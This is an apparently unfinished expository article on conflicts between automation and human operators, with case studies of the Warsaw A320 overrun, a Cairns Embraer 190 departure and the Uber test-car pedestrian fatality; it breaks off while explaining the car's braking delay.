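# Conflict between automation and its human operator: how they come to differ in perception, goals and action

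## What does it mean for automation and its operator to be in conflict?

Automation and its operator are in conflict when they perceive different things, pursue different goals, or give incompatible commands to the same machine, in a way that matters for the task or for safety. Automation here means any system that senses, decides and acts by itself on some part of a task. The operator is the person who supervises it, directs it or shares control with it, such as a pilot using an autopilot, a driver whose car can brake on its own, or a technician running a chemical plant from a control room.

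Conflicts between automation and its operator can be fatal. *GHOST* (Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, 2003) gives the example of a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 that collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002, when an automatic collision-avoidance system conflicted with the human operators. Most of the research comes from aviation, which has used autopilots for decades. In-depth studies are still rare in process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals, according to Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023).

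### Two decision-makers, one machine

Researchers often describe automation and its operator as two agents acting on one physical system. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2012) treat the pilot and the autopilot as agents acting on the aircraft, which also responds to events that neither of them controls, such as a component failure. They call the autopilot an agent only because it can change some of its own settings without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does. An autopilot doesn't need a mind to be an agent in this sense.

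Automation and its operator go through roughly the same steps of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. An autopilot takes the altitude from a sensor, compares it with a stored target, applies a control law and moves the control surfaces. The pilot reads the altimeter, works out whether the aircraft is climbing as it should, and turns a knob or moves the stick. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes this formally. The person and the automated module each select an action, and the system's resulting action depends on both selections and on the relative influence of each. Some features of the situation may be observable to only one of them.

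A choice made in this way depends on a world model, a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the task. The operator can revise these assumptions as events unfold, but for much automation the designers have settled them beforehand. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give the extreme case of a cruise missile, which they class as automatic rather than autonomous because people have made all the choices before launch.

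Three terms from aviation recur in the literature. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to inputs and events. In vertical-speed mode, for example, an autopilot holds a constant rate of climb, while in airspeed mode it varies the rate of climb to hold a constant speed. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This includes what the automation is doing. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. In a typical case, the autopilot has disconnected but the crew still assume it is flying the aircraft.

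### Three definitions

*The ontology of conflict*, a semantic analysis of how people use the word "conflict", finds two basic meanings: hostility between people and incompatibility between propositions. Incompatible positions tend to lead to hostility when the people who hold them feel personally questioned. An automated controller cannot feel questioned, so a definition of conflict based on incompatibility fits it quite well, unlike one based on hostility.

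The most demanding definition in this literature goes back to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. According to Wen's summary of Castelfranchi's *Conflict Ontology* (2000), agents are in conflict when they have at least two contradictory goals, are aware that the goals contradict each other, and have to make a choice. Castelfranchi probably does not hold the awareness condition this strictly. His own abstract mentions only a "goal-based notion of conflict" and treats internal conflict and choice as separate matters. In *The cognition of conflict* (2015), he also asks whether there are objective conflicts that the agents are unaware of, which would be an odd question if awareness were part of the definition. The strict version is still a useful reference point, provided it is read as Wen's summary.

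Pizziol and colleagues define conflict by the agents' actions rather than their awareness. A conflict occurs when agents execute actions that are incoherent at the level of the whole system, meaning that one action tends to take the system to a state Sa and another tends to take it to a different state Sb. Each action may make sense within the plan of the agent that performs it, and the incoherence appears only when someone considers the two actions together.

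Wen and colleagues define conflict more broadly still, as a difference in how the operator and the automated system observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) restates the definition. Under this definition, a conflict can exist before either side acts. For example, if a pressure sensor and the operator give different values for the same pressure, there is an observation conflict.

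The definitions give different answers for a thermostat. Suppose that a thermostat controls heating and cooling to keep a room at 19 degrees, and that someone in the room switches on a portable heater to reach 23. As the air warms, the thermostat starts the cooling. It has a set temperature, a sensor and a switch, but no representation of what the person is trying to achieve. It therefore cannot be aware that the two goals contradict each other, so there is no conflict under the strict definition. Under the definition of Pizziol and colleagues there is a conflict, provided that it matters, because the heater and the cooling drive the room towards different states. Wen's definition also covers the case. Wen argues that a control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that carries out the command) already has the basic units of AI and can be a party to a conflict. *The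 Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) gives a real counterpart from smart buildings, in which a system saves energy by turning off a light that the user has just turned on.

In the thesis, Wen adds that an action conflict can occur only if the controller's priority is equal to or higher than the operator's, since otherwise the operator can override the controller. By that test, a thermostat that anyone can switch off could not be in an action conflict with its user. The requirement seems sensible for an operator who knows about the override and has time to use it, but it is less convincing for one who has not noticed that anything is wrong.

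Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, put ten general aviation pilots in a flight simulator with an autopilot that the researchers had designed. Shortly after take-off, air traffic control told the pilots to level off because of another aircraft 600 feet above them. After they levelled off, the speed came close to the permitted maximum, and the autopilot began to climb at 1,000 feet per minute to keep the speed down, which took the aircraft towards the traffic. One pilot avoided the conflict by reducing speed early. Of the other nine, only one resolved it. Seven never detected it according to the paper's table of results, or eight according to its text.

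A definition that required awareness would exclude those seven or eight cases, which are arguably the ones that should worry a safety engineer most. The awareness condition therefore seems like a mistake in the study of accidents, though it may be useful in the psychology of quarrels.

Dropping it creates the opposite risk, that every trivial discrepancy counts as a conflict. Two altimeters, for example, rarely agree to the foot. Dehais and colleagues address this by adopting the computer scientist Steve Easterbrook's description of a conflict as "a difference that matters". In their example, a pilot's plan calls for flap setting 2 and the pilot selects 3. They do not count this as a conflict, because the aircraft can still land. Poor visibility does count, because the pilot in the example cannot land properly without seeing the ground. Their model compares a pilot's plan with the actual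 flight, not a pilot with an autopilot, but the same test is easy to apply to automation. Pizziol and colleagues do so, counting incoherent actions as a conflict only when the actions or their consequences matter for the mission or for safety.

### Differences in knowledge, goals and resources

Pizziol and colleagues classify conflicts as epistemic, logical or physical, according to what makes the actions incoherent. Altitude clearly illustrates the contrast between knowledge and goals.

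Suppose two agents both control an aircraft's altitude and both aim for 5,000 feet. One estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and commands a descent, while the other estimates it at 4,000 feet and commands a climb. They share a goal but work against each other because their estimates differ, which makes this an epistemic conflict, or a conflict of knowledge.

Now suppose both agents have the correct altitude, 4,000 feet, but one aims for 6,000 feet and the other for 2,000. One again commands a climb and the other a descent. This is a logical conflict because the goals contradict each other, and a better altimeter would not resolve it.

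A physical conflict arises when the goals are compatible in principle but there are not enough resources to achieve both. In Pizziol and colleagues' example, one agent requires a certain rate of climb and another a certain rate of turn, and the engines may not have enough thrust for both. The conflict would disappear with more thrust.

The classes are useful because each type of conflict needs a different solution. An epistemic conflict requires someone to correct or share information, a logical conflict requires a trade-off between the goals, and a physical conflict requires a sensible division of the resource. Someone who sees only that the pilot is pulling up while the autopilot pushes down cannot tell which solution is needed.

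These three types of conflict also map fairly well onto perception, goals and action. Epistemic conflicts are conflicts of perception in a broad sense. They include observation conflicts, where the operator and the automation have different values for the same quantity (6,000 feet against 4,000), and interpretation conflicts, where they draw different conclusions about the situation. Logical conflicts are goal conflicts, where the two pursue end states that cannot both be reached. Physical conflicts belong to action, since they arise only when both agents use the same equipment.

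The fit is imperfect, because any of the three classes of conflict can end in incompatible commands. The class identifies where the problem began, which may not be where it becomes visible. The definitions also disagree about when a conflict begins. Wen considers the two altitude estimates to be in conflict as soon as they differ significantly, while Pizziol and colleagues see no conflict until somebody acts on them.

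### Conflict, fault, failure and human error

Accident investigators spoke of faults, failures and human error long before anyone spoke of conflict, so one may ask whether the new term adds anything. A fault is an abnormal condition in part of a system, such as a sensor whose readings drift, stick at one value or are off by a constant amount. A failure is the loss of a function that the system should perform. Human error is an unintended mistake by a person. Wen distinguishes it from violation, where the operator knowingly breaks a rule, and from sabotage.

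All of these describe one party, while conflict is a relation between two, so a fault or failure can occur without a conflict, and vice versa. A sensor can break without causing any conflict if the operator and the automation both detect the fault. Wen's example of a conflict without a failure is phantom braking, where a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there while the driver can see a clear road. A conflict can also cause a failure, for instance when an action conflict damages an actuator.

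Wen nevertheless ties conflict closely to faults. In the thesis, a conflict in a process plant is "based on a fault", and an action conflict requires a confirmed fault. Wen lists the common causes as sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage. This may suit a chemical plant, where operators usually step in because a reading is outside its normal range, but it seems too narrow as a general account. In the flight simulator, no sensor had failed and there had been no attack. The autopilot climbed because its designers had programmed it to climb near maximum speed. If there was a defect, it was that the design gave the pilots poor feedback about the change.

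"Human error" is not a false description of the pilots' part in this, but it leaves out their preparation and their reported workload. Pizziol and colleagues had told them to expect abnormal situations, made them explain the autopilot's logic until they could recall it at least twice, and given them an hour of training that included this behaviour. After the flight, the pilots who had missed the conflict said that their workload had been high and that they had been busy entering instructions into the autopilot's control panel.

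The operators themselves confuse these categories. Later in the same scenario, air traffic control told the pilots to accelerate during a descent, and the autopilot levelled off, again as designed. Only one pilot said he understood why, and the others concluded that the autopilot had failed. This was an automation surprise. Surprise is distinct from conflict, since most of the pilots had been in conflict with the autopilot during the earlier climb without being surprised.

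### How a conflict develops

In Wen's account, the full sequence of a conflict runs from observation through interpretation to action. The automation and its operator have different values for the same quantity, so they reach different conclusions about the situation and therefore act differently. Wen gives the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example. A faulty sensor gave a wrong value for the angle at which the wing met the air. An automatic system known as MCAS acted on that value and pushed the nose down, while the pilots, who had other evidence about what the aircraft was doing, tried to pull it up.

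A conflict can also start when the automation and the operator interpret the same reading differently. Suppose a reading in a plant goes out of range and sets off an alarm. The controller responds as its rules require, but the operator has seen a flood of alarms that meant nothing and treats this one as another nuisance. Replacing the sensor would not resolve the conflict. Wen uses this case to show how a measurement that both accept can still lead to opposed actions.

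The conflict may also begin directly in action. Wen describes this as either the human or the automation provoking it. The light in the smart building is probably an example, since the user and the system can agree that the light is on and uses electricity and still act against each other. They differ over the goal, but Wen's sequence has no separate step for goals, so a goal conflict appears as an action conflict with no visible origin. This weakness is a reason to keep the logical class of Pizziol and colleagues alongside Wen's scheme.

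A conflict can end at observation, before it leads to conflicting actions. In Wen's computer simulation of a tank that separates oil from gas, sand contaminated the level sensor, so the automation registered a rising oil level while the operator read a normal one from a gauge on the tank. The operator suspected the sand and flushed the sensor, which ended the disagreement before anyone had touched the valve. Because Wen scripted both the fault and the response, the simulation illustrates that a conflict can end this way but does not show how often real ones do.

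The sequence can also feed back on itself, because whatever the two parties do changes the state of the machine and therefore what both observe next. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle on the human side. In flight simulator experiments, operators in a conflict showed attentional tunnelling: they devoted most of their attention to resolving the conflict and neglected other information, including visual and audible alarms. Their situation awareness then deteriorated, so a disagreement over a single action could leave them less aware of everything else.

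## Why can a rule-bound system not tell when its model of the world is wrong?

A rule-bound system is automation whose designers have fixed its responses in advance through written rules, thresholds or control laws. Its rules test a stand-in for the condition the designers cared about, and nothing in the system checks whether the stand-in still matches that condition. When it no longer does, the system keeps acting as before, and the operator may be the only one who can see that something is wrong.

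The seat-belt warning in a car is a simple case. The designers want a chime when a passenger isn't wearing a belt. The car can't detect a passenger directly, so they fit a weight sensor in the seat and a switch in the buckle. A heavy shopping bag sets off the chime, and a passenger who fastens the belt behind their back silences it. In both cases the sensor, the switch and the rule are working properly.

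Designers have the system test for a stand-in, P, because P goes together with the condition that matters, C, in the situations they have considered. In other situations, P can be true while C is false, so the system acts when it shouldn't, or C can be true while P is false, so it fails to act when it should. The system can't detect either mismatch because it computes only P. Checking whether P and C still go together would require independent access to C, and if the system had that, the designers would not have needed P.

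Many systems have checks that compare two sensors or reject a reading that changes impossibly fast. But each check tests another indirect measure of the real situation, which someone chose with a particular failure in mind. A rule-bound system can therefore detect errors in its model, but only the kinds its designers anticipated.

People rely on stand-ins too. Unlike a rule-bound system, a person can use evidence that nobody listed beforehand and stop trusting a cue that seemed fine a moment ago, though people don't always do so.

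### Literal-minded machines

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, calls such systems "literal-minded." *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) defines a literal-minded system as one that can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is actually in. Its actions are right for the world in the model, but they may be unexpected or harmful if the actual world is different.

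Woods credits the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener saw the danger as partly political and warned against the selfish exploitation of machines in fields that had until then belonged to people. He also argued that a decision-making machine that can't learn will follow its rules literally, so people should examine those rules before letting it decide anything for them. He limited this claim to machines that can't learn, which leaves open whether learning would solve the problem.

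Woods and Erik Hollnagel turned the warning into a contrast between people and machines in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). They argue that artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in how things turn out. Sidney Dekker and Woods return to the idea in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), which examines the two 737 MAX crashes. The title refers to the danger of automation that is wrong about the world, has the authority to act on its error, and gives the operator little sign of what it is doing.

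A machine also has only indirect evidence of what its operator intends. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable about a man who has to enter one number when a screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number in response to B, and the machine blows up instead of shutting down. Many people in the parable conclude that the operator made an error and that no further explanation is needed. But the machine's designers had let the number stand as proof of what the man wanted, and had given the machine no other way to detect it.

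Literal-minded systems also tend to be brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when a situation falls outside what the designers assumed. A driver who enters fog can slow down gradually, but a rule with a threshold gives the same response right up to the threshold and a different one beyond it. The operator may get no sign that the threshold is near.

### What the photocopier could detect

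In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman examined how a machine keeps track of what its user is doing. Working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she studied a help system attached to a large photocopier. Users told the system what sort of copies they wanted. It selected a plan and displayed instructions one step at a time, moving on when it detected that the users had done what the step required. Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs, so that they would talk to each other about what they were doing.

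She transcribed the films in four columns. Two columns held the users' actions, one for those the machine could not detect and one for those it could. The other two held what the machine displayed and the designers' reason for displaying it. The entries below are made up to show how the format works.

| Users: not detectable by the machine | Users: detectable by the machine | Machine: visible to the users | Machine: design rationale |
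|---|---|---|---|
| They discuss which way up the page should go, and put it on the glass | They close the cover | "Press Start" | The document is in place, so copying can begin |
| They take the page off the glass to look at it again | They close the cover | "Press Start" | The document is in place, so copying can begin |

The machine treats a closed cover as a sign that there is a document on the glass. In the second row there is no document, but the machine's side of the table is the same. The two middle columns hold everything that the users and the machine share. What the users say, point at or puzzle over appears only in the left-hand column, and the designers' reasons appear only in the right-hand one, where the users can't see them. A colleague standing at the copier would have used what was in the left-hand column to make sense of the rest.

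Suchman describes two kinds of misunderstanding that result. In a false alarm, users conclude that they have made a mistake when they haven't. They may, for instance, expect a visible response to an action and assume the action failed when they see none. In what she calls a garden path, users do make a mistake, but their action is a valid step in some other procedure, so the machine accepts it and carries on. The resulting trouble appears only later, when its origin is hard to trace.

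Repeated instructions caused similar trouble. If a colleague tells you to do something you have just done, you assume either that the task has another round or that your first attempt didn't work, and you can usually tell which from the circumstances. A machine may repeat an instruction just because its parts have returned to an earlier state, and users then have no way to tell which of the two applies.

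One reply to Suchman is that the photocopier had too few sensors. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that systems built on explicit symbols and rules can respond well to their circumstances, provided that they can perceive them. This seems right, but someone would have to think in advance of each thing the system needs to perceive. A sensor on the glass would have caught the missing page in the table above, but not a page placed upside down or a user who had changed their mind about what to copy.

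### What a controller needs

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a more general account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She lists four conditions for controlling a process, which she takes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby:

- **Goal:** the controller must have a goal, such as keeping a temperature within limits.
- **Action:** it must be able to affect the process.
- **Model:** it must be, or contain, a model of the process.
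- **Observability:** it must be able to find out what state the process is in.

An operator and an automated system working on the same process must each meet all four conditions. A rule-bound system can meet them in every situation its designers tested and later fail to meet one, even though none of its parts has changed. For example, if a sensor reading stops corresponding to the state it stood for, the system no longer observes that state, even though it still receives a reading that appears normal.

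The theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 is much narrower than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, may suggest. It does not prove that any controller that works must have an accurate model of the world.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state S, a regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Each state has a fixed probability. They judge the regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

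Suppose that in one particular state the best regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to a different outcome, z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common overall as z₂. If the regulator always chose z₁ in that state, z₁ would become more common and z₂ rarer. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator can't have been the best. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators thus gives exactly one response to each state. In other words, R is a function of S, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

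A greenhouse controller that opens the vents on hot days and closes them on cool ones is a model in this sense. If a fire is also possible but the designers gave it a probability of zero, it contributes nothing to H(Z), so opening the vents during a fire counts as no worse than closing them. The theorem doesn't constrain what the regulator does in situations that were given zero probability. It also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the actual state. If the controller has only a thermometer, a fire and a very hot day may produce the same reading, and it will then open the vents for both. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a greenhouse that is always frozen has an entropy of zero.

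### Lufthansa 2904 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's automatic systems had blocked the main braking devices for about nine seconds after it first touched the runway, because the landing did not meet the systems' tests for being on the ground.

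An A320 has three means of slowing down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift, so that the weight of the aircraft comes down on the wheels. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines to push against the direction of travel. The wheels also have brakes. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions under which each would work:

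| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheels on both turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculates |

The designers cared about whether the aircraft had landed. As stand-ins for that, they used weight on the wheels and wheel rotation, which in an ordinary landing follow within moments of touchdown. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. Elsewhere the same report also ties the brakes to a speed of 72 knots, so its account of them isn't entirely consistent.

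Before the landing, other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's airspeed and lift close to the ground. Pilots often carry extra speed to guard against it, as Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, and the Lufthansa crew did so, as their manual allowed. The control tower also reported a wind that would have come from ahead and to the right. The crew flew the last part of the approach with the right wing low, a standard way of countering a crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and by then the wind was behind them. At touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the permitted maximum of 10.

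The flight data recorder gives the sequence:

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main landing gear touches down |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Reverser levers at full |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main landing gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully open |
| 12 | 1,756 | Reversers start to move |
| about 13 | about 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
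| 14 | 1,900 | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The aircraft covered 755 metres after first contact before its left landing gear registered the ground. By then it had 1,275 metres of wet runway left.

The best explanation of why the tests failed is in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996). Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for engineering the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, modelled the landing from the official data and his own estimates of some aerodynamic values. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. He calculates that at 152 knots, roughly its speed at first contact, the wings were still producing 51.5 tonnes of lift, leaving 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was enough to compress one shock absorber, but compressing both took 12.6 tonnes. The aircraft was banked,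 which put the load on the right-hand side. Leyman estimates that even with the wings level, the devices would have stayed locked for about four seconds, until the aircraft had slowed to about 143 knots.

The wheel-speed test, the alternative way to open the spoilers, failed as well. With so little weight on the wheels, worn tyres and several millimetres of water on the runway, the wheels aquaplaned, sliding over the water without spinning up. High speed on the flooded runway undermined both tests at once, because the wheels needed weight on them to grip. This defeated the redundancy of accepting either compressed shock absorbers or spinning wheels.

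No sensor had failed. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the systems worked as their designers had specified. The conflict was over interpretation, because the readings were correct but did not count as a landing under the rules. Other evidence was available on board. In the nine seconds between the first contact and the release of the devices, the recorded radio altitude, which is height above the ground measured by radio signal, was zero apart from a single reading of two feet. The tests in the report did not use this measurement.

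### What the pilots knew

The pilots knew that they were on the runway. According to RVS, a University of Bielefeld research group that has collected material on the accident, the landing had seemed normal and smooth to them, if somewhat fast. The pilot flying tried the wheel brakes after the first contact and asked the other pilot for help when they didn't work. The Main Commission believed that the bounce of the right landing gear had given the pilots the false impression that both sides were on the ground. So their model was also wrong about the landing gear, but they were right that the plane had landed, which is what the rule was meant to establish.

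Knowing exactly what was wrong would not have helped the crew much, because they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. They could have got the wheel brakes to work by switching to an alternate mode, but the tyres had little grip. In Leveson's terms, the pilots had the goal of stopping and a roughly adequate model, but lacked the means to act on them. The automation had the means, but neither its model nor its sensors covered a light landing on one side in deep water.

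The pilots had made serious misjudgements before that point. The cockpit instruments displayed the tailwind, and the crew talked about the changing wind, but they didn't act on it or work out whether the runway was long enough at their speed. The Main Commission considers that they could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. It gives the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and says that the design of the braking logic and gaps in the aircraft's manual affected their actions.

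Leyman calculates that the aircraft would have needed about 3,160 metres to stop under the actual conditions. It would have needed 2,745 metres if one main landing gear and the nose wheel had been enough to release the devices, as on the later A330 and A340. He takes the available length to be 2,830 metres, so that logic would have stopped the aircraft with less than 100 metres to spare. (His text gives 2,510 metres, but according to his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) A slower approach or a drier runway would also have prevented the accident. He thinks it is not useful to pick out a single cause, which seems fair.

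He also estimates that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots, while Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3 in winds that might gust by more than that. The aircraft was about 29 knots above its normal speed as it came over the runway. As the reports describe them, the manuals contained no warning that the braking logic had a limit just above the permitted speed.

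Stand-ins commonly fail this way. The pilots added speed because of the windshear and banked because of the crosswind. Both are ordinary precautions, but together they produced a landing that did not meet the rule's criteria for one. An operator who adapts to an unusual situation is, almost by definition, moving away from the situations the designers had in mind.

### The designers' case

The lock was there because spoilers and thrust reversers, which save lives on the ground, can destroy an aircraft in the air. On 26 May 1991, the left thrust reverser of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed by itself as the aircraft climbed out of Bangkok. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 767-300ER*, explains that the reversed exhaust, at high speed and high power, disrupted the airflow over the wing and caused a severe loss of lift. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board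 died.

A designer who writes a test for whether an aircraft is on the ground has to choose between two kinds of error. A lenient test will sometimes release the devices in the air, and a strict one will sometimes hold them back after a landing. The better choice depends on how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do. An aircraft spends most of its operating time in the air, where a wrong release could kill everyone on board. On the ground, a refusal usually delays the devices by a few seconds, and most runways are long enough to allow for that. A designer therefore has good reason to lean towards strictness. The A320's rules fit this reasoning, since they were stricter for the reversers, which needed weight on both sides, than for the spoilers, which could also open on wheel speed.

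It is less clear that the Lauda crash itself shaped the rule that operated at Warsaw. RVS's *The Lauda Air B767 Accident* records only a discussion of whether safeguards that other manufacturers added after Lauda contributed to the delay. The Warsaw aircraft dated from 1990, the year before the Lauda crash, so any such safeguard would have had to be added after it was built.

A lock also does not remove the danger it guards against. The 767 already had switching logic meant to stop its thrust reversers from deploying in flight. Airbus' *A320 in-flight thrust reverser deployment* reports that manufacturers made further changes after 1991 to reduce the risk, but that a reverser still deployed in flight on an A320 in March 2004.

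The argument for a strict test rests on average outcomes, and it doesn't show that Airbus had chosen the best test available. The A330 and A340 rule accepted one main landing gear plus the nose wheel, which is still strong evidence of a landing, and at Warsaw that condition would have been met within about three seconds. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic. This would return the decision to people who can see the runway, but they could mistakenly use these devices in the air.

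Airbus seems to have taken a different approach, at least at first. Leyman had heard informally that the company introduced new logic to remove some of the lift immediately on touchdown but leave enough for the pilots to take off again. With less lift, more weight reaches the wheels, the shock absorbers compress sooner and the tyres grip better. Under this change, weight on the wheels is still the test for whether the aircraft has landed, but an aircraft that has landed is more likely to meet it.

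## How do the operator and the automation come to perceive different situations?

An operator and an automated system can come to perceive different situations in three main ways. They may have different values for the same quantity, they may classify the same object differently, or one may change state without the other detecting it. Faulty sensors cause some of these differences, but all three can arise when every sensor is working.

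### Different values for the same quantity

The simplest case is a faulty sensor that only one party relies on, such as the angle-of-attack sensor that misled the automation on the 737 MAX. An attacker can produce the same effect by feeding false data into a sensor. Wen simulates such an attack on a chemical reactor.

Phantom braking can also begin with a false sensor reading, or the sensor may have correctly detected something harmless, such as a sign above the road, that the software then treated as an obstacle. Drivers can usually say only that the car braked for no visible reason, so their reports are poor evidence of which error caused the braking.

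The operator and the automation can also disagree because they work out a quantity differently. On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 with 94 people on board took off from Cairns, in north-eastern Australia. High ground surrounds much of the airport, so the departure procedure required an early left turn onto a magnetic track of 030°. The track's position on the map depended on where the aircraft began the turn and how tightly it turned.

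The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) explains that the flight management system, a computer that calculates the aircraft's route, kept updating the predicted position of each leg until that leg became active, then held it fixed. Honeywell, which made the system, told investigators that on this flight the system had ended the previous leg early. It appeared to have fixed the 030° track before accounting for where the turn actually began.

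The first officer was flying manually and turned more tightly than the computer had calculated, so the aircraft reached 030° to the left of the computer's track. The pilots' track and the computer's had the same direction but were different lines on the map. The flight director, a symbol on the pilots' displays that shows which way to steer, indicated a right turn. The first officer followed it briefly, then went back to turning left. When the aircraft was established on 030°, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which began a right turn towards the computer's line and the high ground. The captain noticed and told the first officer to turn back. Twelve seconds after the autopilot came on, the crew had switched it to hold a heading of 030°, but by then the aircraft was heading 058°.

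The ATSB found two earlier departures by the same aircraft on which the computer had also put the track too far out. The crews on those flights followed the flight director and joined the wider track. The computer's value was just as doubtful, but no conflict arose because the pilots accepted it.

The disagreement near Cairns also delayed the crew's discovery that the landing gear was still down. They had already forgotten to raise it, because the captain had said "pitch rate" when the first officer would normally have heard "positive rate", the cue for raising the gear. The unexpected turn, along with alerts about two radio altimeters that disagreed, then kept their attention on the flight path. When the captain noticed the gear and raised it, the aircraft was above the maximum speed for doing so. An inspection found no damage. The airline has since fitted its whole Embraer 190 fleet with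 newer avionics that keep updating the track during the turn.

### How Uber's test car classified a pedestrian

The operator and the automation may also detect the same object but classify it differently. In an automated car, the classification affects the software's prediction of where the object will go next.

On 18 March 2018, at about 10 p.m., a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system that Uber was still developing controlled the car, a modified Volvo XC90. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

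The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things:

- **A goal that depended on the label.** The software normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.
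- **The object's tracking history.** This was the record of where the sensors had previously detected it.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and was left with only one position for it. This was a serious flaw, because calculating an object's speed and direction takes at least two positions from different times.

The woman was walking from left to right across the car's path. The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph. Its data show how the label and the prediction changed:

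| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
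| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected her early enough, and the system reported no sensor failure. But for more than four seconds, the system predicted only that she would stand still or move along the road. Even when it kept the same label for her long enough to build up some history, this didn't help much, because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane.

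The label "bicycle" was understandable, since she was pushing one. A human driver might also have been unsure whether she was cycling or walking. But a driver can see that something is crossing the road without knowing what it is, whereas Uber's software relied on its classification of an object to judge whether the object was crossing.

The software also made no proper allowance for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It did not assign them the goal of crossing, although if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, it could predict from their movement that they would cross. The NTSB is not quite consistent about how much this mattered. In one place it gives this omission as a reason why the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Elsewhere it says the software could recognise pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there. The second account fits the described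 design better. On that account, the omission would have been a handicap even if the software had labelled her correctly.

Literal-minded systems can't detect this kind of gap in their world model. Uber knew that people crossed in such places and trained its safety drivers for it with motorised dummies. Drivers told the investigators that they had met such pedestrians on test drives.

### Why the car did not brake

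The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added for situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a very sudden change in braking. Uber called this action suppression. During the delay the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver would take over.

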